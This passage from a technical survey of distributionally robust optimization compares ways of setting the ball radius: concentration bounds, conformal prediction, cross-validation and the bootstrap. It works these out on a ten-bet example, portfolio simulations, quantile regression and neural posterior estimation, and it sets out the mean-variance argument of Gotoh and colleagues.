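where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy prove that this is the same as minimizing the worst-case squared error over a ball in which the predictors may move. If the radius is a root-mean-square distance, and the distance between two sets of predictors is their largest difference in any coordinate, then λ = ε. A rule for the radius is then a rule for λ. With failure probability β, theirs is

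λ = (π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − β/(2d)) / √N,

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. The division by 2d spreads the failure probability over the two tails of d coordinates, and it makes λ grow only like √(log d). With 1,000 observations and β = 0.05, λ is 0.24 for ten predictors and 0.35 for a thousand. The rule assumes regularity conditions on the data and a sample much larger than the square of log d. In the experiments that Blanchet, Kang and Murthy ran, it predicted about as well as a cross-validated λ, and they had to fit the model only once.

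### Bounds for finite samples

The one-degree quantile and the profile quantile are both exact only in the limit. A bound that holds at a given N has to start from an inequality for finite samples, and a Gaussian P shows what such an inequality looks like. Suppose that ξ has independent coordinates with unit variance and that f is any function whose slope never exceeds κ. The probability that the sample average of f falls short of its true mean by κε or more is at most

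exp(−Nε²/2),

which does not involve d. Setting this equal to β makes ε the allowance for an unlucky sample in Junné's coverage bound, 0.24 at N = 100 and β = 0.05, without the term for the average distance. The error it permits is ε times the steepness, which is the penalty that a Wasserstein ball adds to a convex cost on an unbounded space. For one cost function chosen in advance, then, a radius of 0.24 is enough in any dimension. A bound for all decisions needs a further term for the richness of the family of costs.

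Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) establishes guarantees without the curse of dimensionality for a broad class of learning problems, extending well beyond linear costs. According to the summary in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the radius sets the balance between the average loss on the data and how much the loss varies. The guarantee relies on structure in the loss that coverage does not require.

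A recent theorem spells out all of its constants. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, study quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome from d predictors. Its loss is piecewise linear in the prediction error, with different slopes for errors above and below zero. Zhang and colleagues assume only independent samples and a finite moment of some order s above two, a much weaker condition than the light tails behind the coverage radius. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss for every choice of coefficients and intercept, if

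ε = c · (log(2N + 1))^(1/s) / √N.

The radius shrinks at the rate N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for Wasserstein distances of every order p. This rate is possible because the loss depends on the data only through the one-dimensional prediction error. In simulations, the smallest valid radius also shrank at about this rate.

The theorem shows how the radius should scale with N, but the constant c makes the radius too large to use on a data set of ordinary size. The constant contains the term 360√(d + 2), multiplied by a factor that is one for the median and nine for the 90th percentile. For a median regression with ten predictors and 100 observations, the radius is more than 124, and it cannot fall below one until N exceeds about 1.5 million. Because the theorem assumes only a weak moment condition, c also grows like 1/√β as the failure probability β falls, whereas the coverage radius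 depends on β only through a logarithm.

### A radius from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids such constants by calibrating one quantile directly. Given N past scores, it picks a threshold that a new score from the same source should fall below with a stated probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares this with a robust threshold. To get a threshold at or above the true 90th percentile with 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05), conformal prediction raises the percentile level by √(log(1/β)/(2N)), which at N = 1,000 means using the 93.9th percentile of the observed scores. The robust method keeps the observed 90th percentile and adds a radius r to its value, where r is the furthest that any probability mass may move.

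Subtracting the observed 90th percentile from the conformal threshold converts the increase in level into a radius in the units of the score. This radius is roughly the increase in level divided by the density of scores at the target percentile, so it is larger where scores are sparse. In simulations with 1,000 scores, the conformal threshold averaged 0.939 for a uniform distribution on the unit interval, whose true 90th percentile is 0.900. For a standard Gaussian, it averaged 1.550, and the true 90th percentile is 1.282. The implied radii are about 0.04 and 0.27.

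The conformal calculation assumes only independent draws from one source, whose distribution can have any shape. With fewer than 170 scores, this simple correction gives an infinite threshold, but a version based on exact binomial probabilities works with as few as 29.

The comparison recommends the conformal radius as a reference or starting value, but warns that it is not generally a certified Wasserstein radius. The conformal argument controls one percentile and does not guarantee that P lies in the ball. The threshold remains valid for the percentile it came from, but the radius could easily be too small for a higher percentile, where scores are sparser.

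The comparison gives a guaranteed radius only when the scores lie in a bounded interval and have density at least m throughout it. This radius is proportional to 1/m, so it does not exist for a Gaussian. If r is tuned instead, the robust threshold still covers every distribution within r of the data, but the 95 percent guarantee for P no longer follows.

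## Radii chosen by holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap

Many theoretical radii depend on unknown quantities, such as the tails of P or, for the radius of 0.25 in the ten-bet example, the mean μ. Users therefore usually choose the radius from the data. Blanchet and colleagues describe cross-validation as the most popular method in practice. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed ones, is used instead to obtain a certificate that holds at a chosen rate.

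### The procedures step by step

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe three procedures for choosing the radius, each starting from a finite list of candidates. Their list has 28 values: zero, and one to nine times each of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

Holdout and k-fold cross-validation both use validation data to find the radius whose decision has the lowest loss. With holdout, the user keeps the decision and certificate computed from the training data, which is 80 percent of the samples in the experiments. With k-fold cross-validation, the user averages the radii from k holdout runs, then solves the robust problem again on all N samples at that average radius.

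A common variant averages the validation costs over the k runs and then picks a single radius.

The bootstrap procedure starts from a target reliability 1 − β:

1. Draw k resamples, each of size N, from the data with replacement. Any one resample misses about 37 percent of the samples, and these become its validation data.
2. For every resample and every candidate radius, solve the robust problem and record the certificate. Estimate the cost of the decision on the missing samples.
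3. Take the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least the estimated cost in a share 1 − β of the resamples.
4. Solve the robust problem on the original data at that radius.

Unlike holdout and cross-validation, the bootstrap procedure compares the certificate with the cost, and a low cost matters only through that comparison.

### Tuning the ten bets

In the ten-bet example, we can work out what these procedures do. Let ξ̄_T be the mean of the training part and u its direction. At radius ε, the robust decision points along u and has length τ = ‖ξ̄_T‖ − ε. Write v for the average of ⟨u, ξ⟩ over the validation samples. The validation cost of the decision is then

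τ²/2 − τv,

which is lowest at τ = v. With a fine enough list of candidates, the holdout radius is therefore

ε = ‖ξ̄_T‖ − v,

or zero if this difference is negative. Per unit staked, the chosen bets earned ‖ξ̄_T‖ on the training data and v on new data, so the holdout radius is the shortfall between the two.

With 80 training and 20 validation samples, this shortfall averages 0.11, but its standard deviation is about 0.25, mostly because v is computed from only 20 samples. In about a third of data sets the shortfall is negative, and holdout returns SAA. In about a tenth it exceeds 0.43, the radius that makes the certificate valid for every set of stakes. Holdout's decision has an average excess cost of about 0.067, compared with 0.050 for SAA on all 100 samples. Most of the increase comes from training on 80 samples instead of 100, which by itself raises SAA's excess cost to 0.0625, and the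 rest comes from noise in the radius.

Five-fold cross-validation removes much of that noise. A sample that lowers the validation average in one fold also lowers the training average in the other four, so the errors in the five shortfalls largely cancel. Averaging the five radii gives about 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.04. This is still too high, because a fold with a negative shortfall contributes zero and cannot offset a fold with a large positive one. Averaging the costs across folds before choosing the radius avoids this problem and gives about 0.11. This is above 0.087, the best fixed radius for 100 samples, because each fold trains on 80 samples, for which the best radius is 0.11.

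The bootstrap radius depends on the same shortfall. The certificate on a resample is −τ²/2, which is at least the validation cost exactly when τ ≤ v. The bootstrap radius for 90 percent reliability is therefore roughly the 90th percentile of the shortfall over the resamples, about 0.43, whereas the radius that actually achieves 90 percent reliability is about 0.21.

The bootstrap radius is twice as large as it should be because both terms in the shortfall are too noisy. A resample contains repeated points, so its mean is only as accurate as the mean of about 50 fresh samples, and v is computed from only about 37 samples. The procedure treats this extra noise as a risk to the certificate, and drawing more resamples does not remove it.

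The table collects the results for N = 100. The values are approximate.

| Procedure | Average radius | Certificate valid | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0 | 18% | 0.050 |
| Best fixed radius (needs μ) | 0.09 | 50% | 0.046 |
| Holdout, 80/20 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.067 |
| Five-fold, averaging the radii | 0.16 | 78% | 0.050 |
| Five-fold, averaging the costs | 0.11 | 60% | 0.047 |
| Bootstrap, 90% target | 0.43 | over 99% | 0.11 |

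Even the best fixed radius would reduce SAA's excess cost by less than a tenth here, so a tuning procedure has to be quite accurate to be worth using.

### The portfolio simulation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested the procedures on a harder problem with ten assets. Asset i has an average return of 3i percent, so the averages run from 3 to 30 percent, and its risk also rises with i. A shared random factor moves all ten returns together. The investor divides the capital among the assets without short-selling. The objective is the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20 percent of losses. Because they chose the distribution, they could compute the true objective value of every portfolio.

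They first varied the radius directly, with training sets of 30, 300 and 3,000 samples and 200 runs for each size. As ε grows, the portfolio moves towards 10 percent in each asset, whatever the data, because they measure distance in the 1-norm. This makes the penalty proportional to ε times the largest weight, which is smallest when all weights are equal. In these runs, the reliability rises steeply towards 1 near the radius with the lowest out-of-sample cost, which is the unexplained coincidence described earlier.

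We can prove a version of this coincidence in the ten-bet example. At radius ε the true cost of the robust decision is τ²/2 − τ⟨u, μ⟩, where τ is now ‖ξ̄‖ − ε, and the certificate is −τ²/2. The cost is lowest at τ = ⟨u, μ⟩, and the certificate is valid exactly when τ is no larger than that. So whenever SAA is over-optimistic on a sample, the radius with the lowest true cost is also the smallest radius with a valid certificate. That radius varies from sample to sample, and at the best fixed radius the certificate holds only about half the time. The argument uses the quadratic cost, so it does not apply to the portfolio problem, but it makes the pattern there less surprising.

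They then tuned the radius with the holdout method, and the robust portfolios tended to have a lower out-of-sample cost than both the SAA portfolios and those from a rival robust method based on a goodness-of-fit test. The SAA certificate was too optimistic, especially when data were scarce, while the robust certificates were conservative. Five-fold cross-validation reduced the cost slightly further and made the certificates substantially more reliable. The ten-bet table has the same pattern, with reliability rising from 58 to 78 percent when five-fold cross-validation replaces a single split.

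However, the certificates of the performance-driven portfolios did not hold at any prescribed rate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that optimizing the out-of-sample cost can sacrifice reliability, so they introduced the bootstrap procedure. With 50 resamples and targets of 90 and 75 percent, the robust certificates held noticeably more often than required at both targets. They suggest that the overlap between resamples biases the estimated radius. The ten-bet calculation points to another cause, the small amount of information in each resample and validation set.

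They also tried a simpler certificate that involves no ball. It keeps the SAA portfolio and adds a constant, set by the bootstrap, to the reported cost. Its reliability closely matched the target. An investor who only needs a reliable cost estimate can therefore keep the SAA portfolio, and a ball is worth using if it also improves the decision.

Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, used a method similar to the bootstrap procedure. They wanted an upper bound on the average optimal value of a problem with random coefficients, such as the expected largest of three random numbers. They repeatedly split the data at random into training and validation parts. For each candidate radius, they recorded how often the bound from the training part was at least the average optimal value on the validation part, and they chose a radius that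 reached the desired rate.

In their tests on the largest of three lognormal variables, they aimed for the bound to hold in 90 percent of runs and drew 100 data sets at each sample size from 10 to 1,280. It held in all 100 runs at sizes up to 80, and in 97 or 98 at the larger sizes. Each data set came from a different, randomly chosen lognormal distribution, so a radius tuned on one member of the family served for the others. The bound held more often than intended partly because they used a computable approximation, which can only raise it. They also estimated how often the bound holds at each radius from training parts smaller than the full data set, and a smaller data set needs a larger radius.

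### Tuned and theoretical radii side by side

In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio simulation, the best possible radius, the radii chosen by holdout and five-fold cross-validation, and the bootstrap radii for both reliability targets all shrank at roughly N^(−1/2) when averaged over 200 runs. The coverage theorem gives a much slower rate of N^(−1/10) with ten assets. As N grows from 30 to 3,000, a radius becomes ten times smaller at the first rate but only 1.6 times smaller at the second.

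They think N^(−1/2) is likely to be the best rate, since the effect of a faster-shrinking radius would disappear in sampling noise. They call the theoretical rate too pessimistic in practice. But they do not report the theoretical radius for these ten assets, so their simulation compares how fast the radii shrink, not how large they are. Xu and Burer likewise describe the theoretical radius as conservative without giving its value.

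Zhang and colleagues ran a similar simulation for quantile regression with 30 predictors, normally distributed data, and sample sizes N from 10 to 10,000, with 100 trials at each size. In each trial they recorded the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation and the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test points. They also found the smallest radius at which the certificate held in at least 95 percent of trials. All three radii shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−1/2), the rate in their theorem.

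The theorem predicts the rate well, but its constant is large. For 30 predictors and N = 10,000, the formula gives a radius above 20 whatever the quantile, which is more than ten times the largest candidate in the simulation (2.0).

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the sizes of radii. Many scientific models are simulators, which turn parameters into data but give no formula for the probability of the data. Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data, so that it returns a probability distribution over the parameters for any new data. With few simulations, these distributions are often too narrow. Laplante and colleagues train the network against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, based on root-mean-square distance, around the simulated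 pairs. In practice they approximate this by adding ε times the typical steepness of the loss.

One experiment compared three radii on Two Moons, a standard test problem with two parameters and two observed numbers, so d = 4. The sample had 1,024 simulated pairs, and the failure probability was 5 percent.

| Source of the radius | Radius | Running time | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit concentration bound | 8.90 | almost none | The ball contains P with 95% probability |
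| Bootstrap estimate of the distance to P | 0.129 | 34 seconds | The same, up to the error of the bootstrap |
| Holdout | of order 0.001 | over 1,000 seconds | No coverage |

The theoretical radius uses the explicit constants from Fournier's paper on expected Wasserstein distance. The bound on the typical distance, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, is

2R √(0.73 log N + 1.26) / N^(1/4),

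where R is half the side of a box that contains the data. With R = 1.12 this comes to about 1.0. Converting to ordinary distance in four dimensions multiplies it by two. Markov's inequality, which turns a bound on an average into a bound that holds with 95 percent probability, multiplies it by a further √20, or about 4.5. The product is 8.90.

The radius of 8.90 is too large to be informative. The box has a diagonal of 4.48, so no two distributions on it can be further apart than that, and the ball contains all of them. With 16,384 simulations the radius is still 5.11. The radius is also not fully rigorous, because the noise in Two Moons is unbounded and the box holds only about 95 percent of the probability.

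Much of the 8.90 comes from Markov's inequality rather than the difficulty of coverage. If the data were confined to the box, changing one sample could change the squared distance by at most the squared diagonal divided by N. With the same bound on the average squared distance, McDiarmid's inequality would then give a radius of about 2.2, still 17 times the bootstrap value.

The bootstrap in this comparison estimates the distance between the data and P, whereas the one in the portfolio simulation estimates how often the certificate holds. Laplante and colleagues consider the bootstrap error negligible with enough resamples, but this may be too optimistic in high dimensions. A standard bootstrap measures how far resamples lie from the original sample, and 63 percent of the probability need not move because it sits on points that both contain. In the ten-bet example, the remaining 37 percent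 moves an average distance of at most 4.4, so the bootstrap distance averages at most 1.6, while the true distance averages at least 2.3. The problem may be milder in Two Moons, which has only four dimensions.

Holdout gives radii around a hundred or more times smaller than the bootstrap estimate of 0.129. Laplante and colleagues reserved 10 percent of the pairs for validation and tried ten radii between 0.001 and 10, using earlier results to choose each new one. The chosen radii lie near the bottom of that range, so the lower limit may have affected them.

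The validation score measured calibration rather than the loss itself. It compared the network's stated uncertainty with how often the true parameters fall where the network predicts. With a coverage radius, the exact worst-case loss bounds the true loss with 95 percent probability, and the true loss in turn limits two kinds of miscalibration. The holdout radius does not have this guarantee, so the remaining evidence is that the network was well calibrated on the validation and test data.

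Two Moons also leaves the ball little to correct, because ordinary training was already close to perfectly calibrated on average, though less consistently from run to run. On a harder benchmark, a predator-prey model with 2,048 simulations, ordinary training gave overconfident results and test loss was lowest at a radius of 0.14. The tuned radius can therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred between two problems of the same type.

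The size of the gap also depends on which theorem supplies the theoretical radius. In the ten-bet example, coverage requires a radius of at least 2.3, which is 14 or more times the 0.11 or 0.16 given by five-fold cross-validation. The loss-aware radius of 0.43 is only about three to four times the cross-validated one. The theoretical radius can even be smaller than the data-driven one. A radius of 0.40 guarantees a valid bound for every set of stakes with 90 percent reliability, while the bootstrap radius for the same reliability is about 0.43. In regression, the profile-inference rule of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy predicted about as well as cross-validation, so tuning added computation with little benefit.

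### Further weaknesses of tuning

Blanchet and colleagues warn that cross-validation can be inconsistent: it may fail to identify the best decision even with unlimited data. In multivariate regression, neither holdout nor leave-one-out validation guarantees consistency. For k-fold cross-validation, they cite the condition that k/N tends to one while N − k grows without limit, where N is the sample size. A fixed k such as 5 does not satisfy this condition, and they find it unclear whether such a small k always suits the sample size.

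The warning does not apply to the ten bets, because the training mean and the holdout decision both approach μ as the training and holdout sets grow. The warning matters more when tuning must choose among discrete options, such as which predictors to include in a regression.

The winning validation score is also too low, because the user has picked the lowest of many noisy scores. This is the optimizer's curse applied to the radius. In the ten-bet example with an 80/20 split, the lowest validation cost averages about 0.03 below the true cost of the chosen decision. This bias is much smaller than SAA's 0.10 because only one number, rather than ten, is tuned on the validation data. An unbiased estimate of the final cost would need a third part of the data that played no role in the tuning.

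The chosen radius also depends on the validation score. Laplante and colleagues compared four scores on the predator-prey model. Selecting by their calibration measure gave uncertainty estimates closest to the correct level. Selecting by ordinary prediction loss, or by the gap between the actual and stated coverage of the 95 percent regions, gave wider distributions. The coverage gap shrank almost continuously as ε grew, so minimizing it favors a large radius. The fourth score, based on the distance from a reference point, led to overconfidence. Users must therefore still decide what they want the radius to achieve. The calibration score is also estimated from a small validation set, and Laplante and colleagues kept its formula simple because a more flexible one would overfit and give a poor radius.

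Tuning the radius also multiplies the computation. With 28 candidate radii, holdout solves the robust problem 28 times, five-fold cross-validation 141 times, and the bootstrap with 50 resamples 1,401 times. This is manageable for a linear program with ten assets. For the predator-prey model with 1,024 simulations, training one network at a fixed radius took 93 seconds, while the full search with ten candidates and a final retraining took 1,521 seconds.

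## Why the best-performing radius is small when the data do not shift

For the ten bets, five-fold cross-validation gave a radius of about 0.11 when the costs were averaged across folds. The best fixed radius is 0.087, and the radius that bounds the cost of every set of stakes is 0.43. The guaranteed radius is larger because it has to allow for an unusually bad sample, while the average cost depends on errors that mostly cancel from one sample to the next.

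### The best radius for the ten bets

At radius ε the robust decision is ξ̄ − εu, where u = ξ̄/‖ξ̄‖ is the direction of the sample mean. (Samples in which ‖ξ̄‖ is below ε practically never occur at the radii of interest.) The excess cost is half the squared distance from μ, and expanding the square gives

average excess cost = ½ (d/N + ε² − 2ε · E⟨u, ξ̄ − μ⟩).

The last expectation is the average amount by which the sample overstates the profit per unit staked in the chosen direction. It would be zero if u were fixed in advance.

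Stein's lemma gives its value. For a Gaussian vector ξ̄ with mean μ and independent coordinates of variance 1/N, and a smooth function g,

E⟨g(ξ̄), ξ̄ − μ⟩ = (1/N) · E[Σⱼ ∂gⱼ/∂ξ̄ⱼ].

Here g(ξ̄) is the unit vector u. Moving ξ̄ along its own direction leaves u unchanged, and moving it in any of the d − 1 perpendicular directions turns u at a rate of 1/‖ξ̄‖. The sum of derivatives is therefore (d − 1)/‖ξ̄‖. The average excess cost is lowest when ε equals the expectation, so the best radius is

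ε = ((d − 1)/N) · E[1/‖ξ̄‖] = 0.09 × 0.966 ≈ 0.087.

Any radius between zero and twice this value does at least as well as SAA on average.

The best-performing radius is the mean of the sample's over-optimism, ⟨u, ξ̄ − μ⟩, and the radius that makes the certificate reliable is an upper quantile of it. The radius of 0.25 in the earlier table is the 95th percentile. The mean is of order 1/N, because positive and negative errors cancel except for the small bias from choosing u with the same data. The quantile is of order 1/√N. With 10,000 samples, the best radius is 0.0009 and the radius for every set of stakes is 0.043, so the ratio between them has grown from 5 to almost 50.

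The best radius depends on μ only through the typical length of ξ̄, which we can estimate from the data. If we replace E[1/‖ξ̄‖] by 1/‖ξ̄‖, the decision is almost the classical James-Stein estimator, which shortens the sample mean to reduce its average error. This decision has an average excess cost of 0.047, as low as that of five-fold cross-validation, and needs no validation data. With a single bet, d − 1 is zero and the best Wasserstein radius is practically zero.

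In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio simulation, the best radius shrank roughly like N^(−1/2) rather than 1/N, probably because they found the best radius for each training set separately and then averaged. In the ten-bet example, the best radius for one sample is ⟨u, ξ̄ − μ⟩ if this is positive and zero otherwise. Because negative values are set to zero, the errors don't cancel in the average. The average falls 22-fold, from about 0.10 at N = 100 to 0.0045 at N = 10,000, while the best fixed radius falls almost 100-fold. For still larger N, the average shrinks at a rate close to N^(−1/2). Choosing the best radius for each sample requires knowing μ, and a single radius fixed for all samples has to be smaller.

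### A little robustness changes the variance more than the mean

The calculation for the ten bets is a special case of a more general pattern. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, and φ-divergences. Instead of a ball they use a penalty:

max over x of min over Q of { E_Q[reward] + (1/δ) · divergence of Q from the data }.

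The robustness parameter δ plays the role of the radius. Setting δ = 0 gives SAA, and each δ gives the same decision as a ball of some radius ε.

For small δ the inner minimum is easy to find. The worst reweighting takes weight from high rewards and adds it to low ones, in proportion to their distance from the average. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this lowers the expected reward by δ times its variance, and the penalty gives back half of that. The robust problem is therefore approximately

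max over x of { average reward − (δ/2) × variance of the reward }.

Gotoh and colleagues define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the expected reward falls under the worst reweighting of the probabilities. For smooth divergences, it is proportional to the variance of the reward, so when a decision has a low-variance reward, its expected reward changes little if the probabilities are slightly wrong.

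With an unlimited sample, the decision at δ = 0 maximizes the mean reward. The mean is flat there, so moving the decision by an amount proportional to δ lowers it only in proportion to δ². The variance is not flat there, and it falls in proportion to δ. In the ten-bet example, cutting all the optimal stakes by 10 percent lowers the variance by 19 percent and the mean by 1 percent.

A finite sample adds a correction to the mean. The same three researchers write the result, in Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, in a form equivalent to

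mean reward at δ ≈ mean reward of SAA + ρδ/N − κδ²/2,

where κ is positive and ρ can have either sign. The term with ρ arises because robustness changes how much the decision varies between samples, and how much that variation costs. The theorem assumes a smooth, strictly concave reward, an unconstrained decision, large N and small δ.

The right-hand side is a parabola in δ. Setting its derivative to zero gives

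δ = ρ/(κN), with a gain over SAA of ρ²/(2κN²).

If ρ is negative, the parabola falls from δ = 0 onwards, so the best nonnegative δ is zero and robustness does not improve the mean.

For the ten bets with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ρ is 10 and κ is 1, so the best δ at N = 100 is 0.1. This δ shortens the sample mean by about a tenth, much as the Wasserstein radius of 0.087 does. The radius of a Kullback-Leibler ball grows with the square of δ, so the matching ball has a radius of about 0.005, whereas the ball that bounds the cost of every set of stakes has a radius of 0.092.

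The gain is of order 1/N² and SAA's excess cost is of order 1/N, so the relative benefit disappears as data accumulate. In the ten-bet example, the best radius removes 8 percent of SAA's excess cost at N = 100 and less than a tenth of a percent at N = 10,000. This agrees with a result by Lam that Gotoh and colleagues discuss: no method in a broad class, including DRO and common forms of regularization, can improve on SAA's excess cost in the large-sample limit.

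### When robustness makes the average worse

Robustness corrects the errors in the sample when ρ is positive and adds to them when ρ is negative. Take a single bet whose payoff has mean one and variance one, and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. Then ρ equals one plus the skewness of the payoff. For a Gaussian payoff, ρ is 1. Robustness can help slightly here even with one bet, because a Kullback-Leibler ball shrinks the stake in proportion to its size. For a payoff of 2 minus an exponentially distributed loss, the skewness is −2 and ρ is −1. When a sample happens to contain several large losses, its mean is too low and its variance is too high. The robust decision responds to the high variance by cutting a stake that is already too small.

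Anderson and Philpott (2021), in *Improving sample average approximation using distributional robustness*, derive conditions of this kind for quadratic costs. Philpott, Keehan and Anderson (2022), in *SDDP and Model Predictive Control*, state the general criterion that DRO has a lower average cost than SAA exactly when the bias it adds raises the average cost by less than the reduced variability of the decision lowers it.

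The clearest case is a single bet with a positive payoff and a total-variation ball, which limits Σᵢ|qᵢ − 1/N| to at most ε. Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, sets out the result. The worst distribution moves probability ε/2 from the largest observation to the smallest, which lowers the stake by ε/2 times the range R of the sample. The gain over SAA is

(ε/2) · Cov(ξ̄, R) − (ε²/8) · E[R²].

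If the payoff is symmetric about its mean, the covariance is zero and any positive radius worsens performance. If the distribution has a long right tail, samples with a high outlier have both a high mean and a wide range, so a small radius lowers the stake in the samples where it is too high. For an exponential payoff with mean one and N = 30, for example, the formula gives a best radius of 0.015, which removes only about 3 percent of SAA's excess cost.

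Robustness can make decisions larger and more variable. Gotoh and colleagues construct a concave reward for which the best decision is 1. With ten observations, robustness raises the average decision by 0.75 and the variance of the decisions from 0.1 to 0.8.

In some problems, however, the best radius is large. Suppose that the cost is (x − ξ)²/2, so the task is to estimate the mean of ξ, and that ξ is uniform. Philpott shows that once a total-variation ball is large enough to move about half of the probability, the robust decision is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. For 100 draws from the unit interval, the variance of this midpoint is about one sixteenth of the variance of the sample mean. The ball removes almost all of SAA's excess cost because the extremes of a uniform sample are more informative about the mean than the sample average is. The example is consistent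 with the theorem of Gotoh and colleagues, which describes only small δ, but it means that a list of candidate radii should include values far from zero.

### Optimistic models

If ρ is negative, the parabola peaks at a negative δ. Gotoh and colleagues interpret a negative δ as distributionally optimistic optimization, in which the inner problem picks the most favorable distribution near the data instead of the worst. In the ten-bet example with a Wasserstein ball, this would lengthen the sample mean instead of shortening it. Whenever ρ is not zero and N is large enough, either a pessimistic or an optimistic model has a higher mean reward than SAA.

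Their example is an inventory problem with a selling price of 10 and a purchase cost of 9. Demand is usually slightly above 250 but occasionally falls far below. They solved the problem on 5,000 simulated data sets of 30 observations each. SAA earned 189 on average, and no pessimistic model did better. The best optimistic model earned 193. (This reward has a kink, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.)

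However, optimism increases the worst-case sensitivity to first order in δ, and the gain in the mean is only of order 1/N². The sign of the best δ is also hard to learn from little data. Gotoh and colleagues' bootstrap estimate had the correct sign in 88 percent of data sets with 30 observations but only 49 percent of those with 15. An optimistic problem can also lose convexity, which makes it harder to solve.

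### Losses for which the radius does not matter

For some combinations of loss and ball, neither a pessimistic nor an optimistic radius changes the decision. The newsvendor's cost with a 1-Wasserstein ball is the example from the first section. Philpott gives another, the squared loss (x − ξ)² with a ball based on root-mean-square distance. If ξ can be any real number, the worst-case loss is

(√(average squared error) + ε)².

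This expression increases with the average squared error, so the same x minimizes both, and the robust decision is the sample mean at every radius.

Cross-validation cannot choose a radius in these cases because all candidates have the same validation score. Someone who needs a reliable certificate has to set the radius another way.

The insensitivity depends on the ball as well as the loss. With a 1-Wasserstein ball on the whole line, the worst-case squared loss is infinite for every decision whenever ε > 0. If ξ is confined to an interval, the optimal decision is the interval's midpoint once the radius is large enough. Kullback-Leibler balls do change the order quantity in inventory problems, including the next example.

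### The case against both common rules

Gotoh and colleagues conclude that both common ways of choosing the radius miss the main benefit of robustness. A fixed confidence level of 90 or 95 percent ignores the cost function, and they see no reason to expect good results from it on new data. Maximizing the estimated mean reward does account for the cost function, but it relies on a nearly second-order effect and ignores the much larger change in variance. They expect the fixed confidence levels to be too conservative and the mean-maximizing rule to be not conservative enough.

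Their alternative is to estimate the mean and the variance of the reward for each δ and to look at the trade-off between them, which they call the robust mean-variance frontier:

1. Draw a bootstrap data set of size N from the original data.
2. Solve the robust problem on it for every candidate δ.
3. Compute the mean and the variance of each decision's reward on the original data.
4. Repeat many times. For each δ, average the means and the variances, and add to the variance the spread of the means across bootstrap data sets.

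The user then picks a δ beyond which reducing the variance further would lower the mean reward too much. This is a judgement, since the theory does not determine how much mean reward to give up for a given reduction in variance.

Gotoh and colleagues tested the idea on three problems, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence throughout. The first is a simulated inventory problem with a price of 30 and a unit cost of 2. Demand is exponential with mean 10 in 70 percent of cases and mean 100 in the rest. With these numbers, we calculate that the best order is about 150 units, which earns 609 on average. An order of 125 earns 1 percent less with 22 percent lower variance, and an order of 100 earns 5 percent less with 44 percent lower variance. Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern with samples of 10, 30 and 50 observations, and the shape of the bootstrap frontier came closer to the true one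 as the sample grew.

The second problem is a portfolio of ten US industry groups with an exponential utility function, fitted to 50 monthly returns from April 1968 to June 1972 and tested on three later periods of 50 months. Maximizing the bootstrap estimate of mean utility gave δ = 0, which is SAA. The frontier suggested a δ between 2 and 5. Confidence levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent corresponded to δ = 30, 31 and 33, and even 20 percent corresponded to 23. On the later data, a larger δ consistently meant lower mean utility and lower variance, and the high-confidence portfolios lost substantial mean utility.

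The third problem is a logistic regression that classifies breast tumors from three measurements. The model was fitted to 285 cases and tested on the other 284. Small values of δ considerably reduced the variance of the log-likelihood on the test cases, with little effect on its mean.

These experiments support the claim that a fixed confidence level is too conservative more strongly than the claim that maximizing the mean is too lax. The portfolio example shows that the usual confidence levels allow only a narrow range of cautious decisions. But whether δ = 3 is better than δ = 0 depends on how much the investor should care about the variance. An exponential utility function already accounts for risk aversion, so an investor who maximizes expected utility has no further reason to dislike variance in utility. The variance isn't needed to account for sampling error either, because the mean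 already averages over training samples, including the bad ones. The remaining argument is about sensitivity, that the variance matters because the distribution may differ from the one that produced the data.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, respond to criticism that DRO is too conservative by minimizing a weighted average of the SAA cost and the worst-case cost, with weight θ on the worst case. For the ten bets, the weighted objective is the sample average plus θε‖x‖, so choosing θ is the same as choosing a smaller radius, θε. With a ball of radius 2.3, the smallest that coverage requires, a weight of about 0.04 reproduces the best-performing radius of 0.087.

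### What each radius costs without a shift

The following table shows the average excess cost in the ten-bet example and the average variance of the cost on a new draw of ξ. This variance equals the squared length of the decision.

| Decision | Radius | Average excess cost | Average variance of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0 | 0.050 | 1.10 |
| Lowest average cost | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.93 |
| Certificate valid for the robust decision in 95% of samples | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.64 |
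| Certificate valid for every set of stakes in 95% of samples | 0.43 | 0.105 | 0.39 |
| No bets | above ‖ξ̄‖ | 0.500 | 0 |

The variance column illustrates the argument of Gotoh and colleagues. Going from SAA to a radius of 0.25 cuts the variance by 42 percent and raises the average cost by 0.01, or 2 percent of what the best decision earns. A radius of 0.174 gives the same average cost as SAA with 30 percent lower variance.

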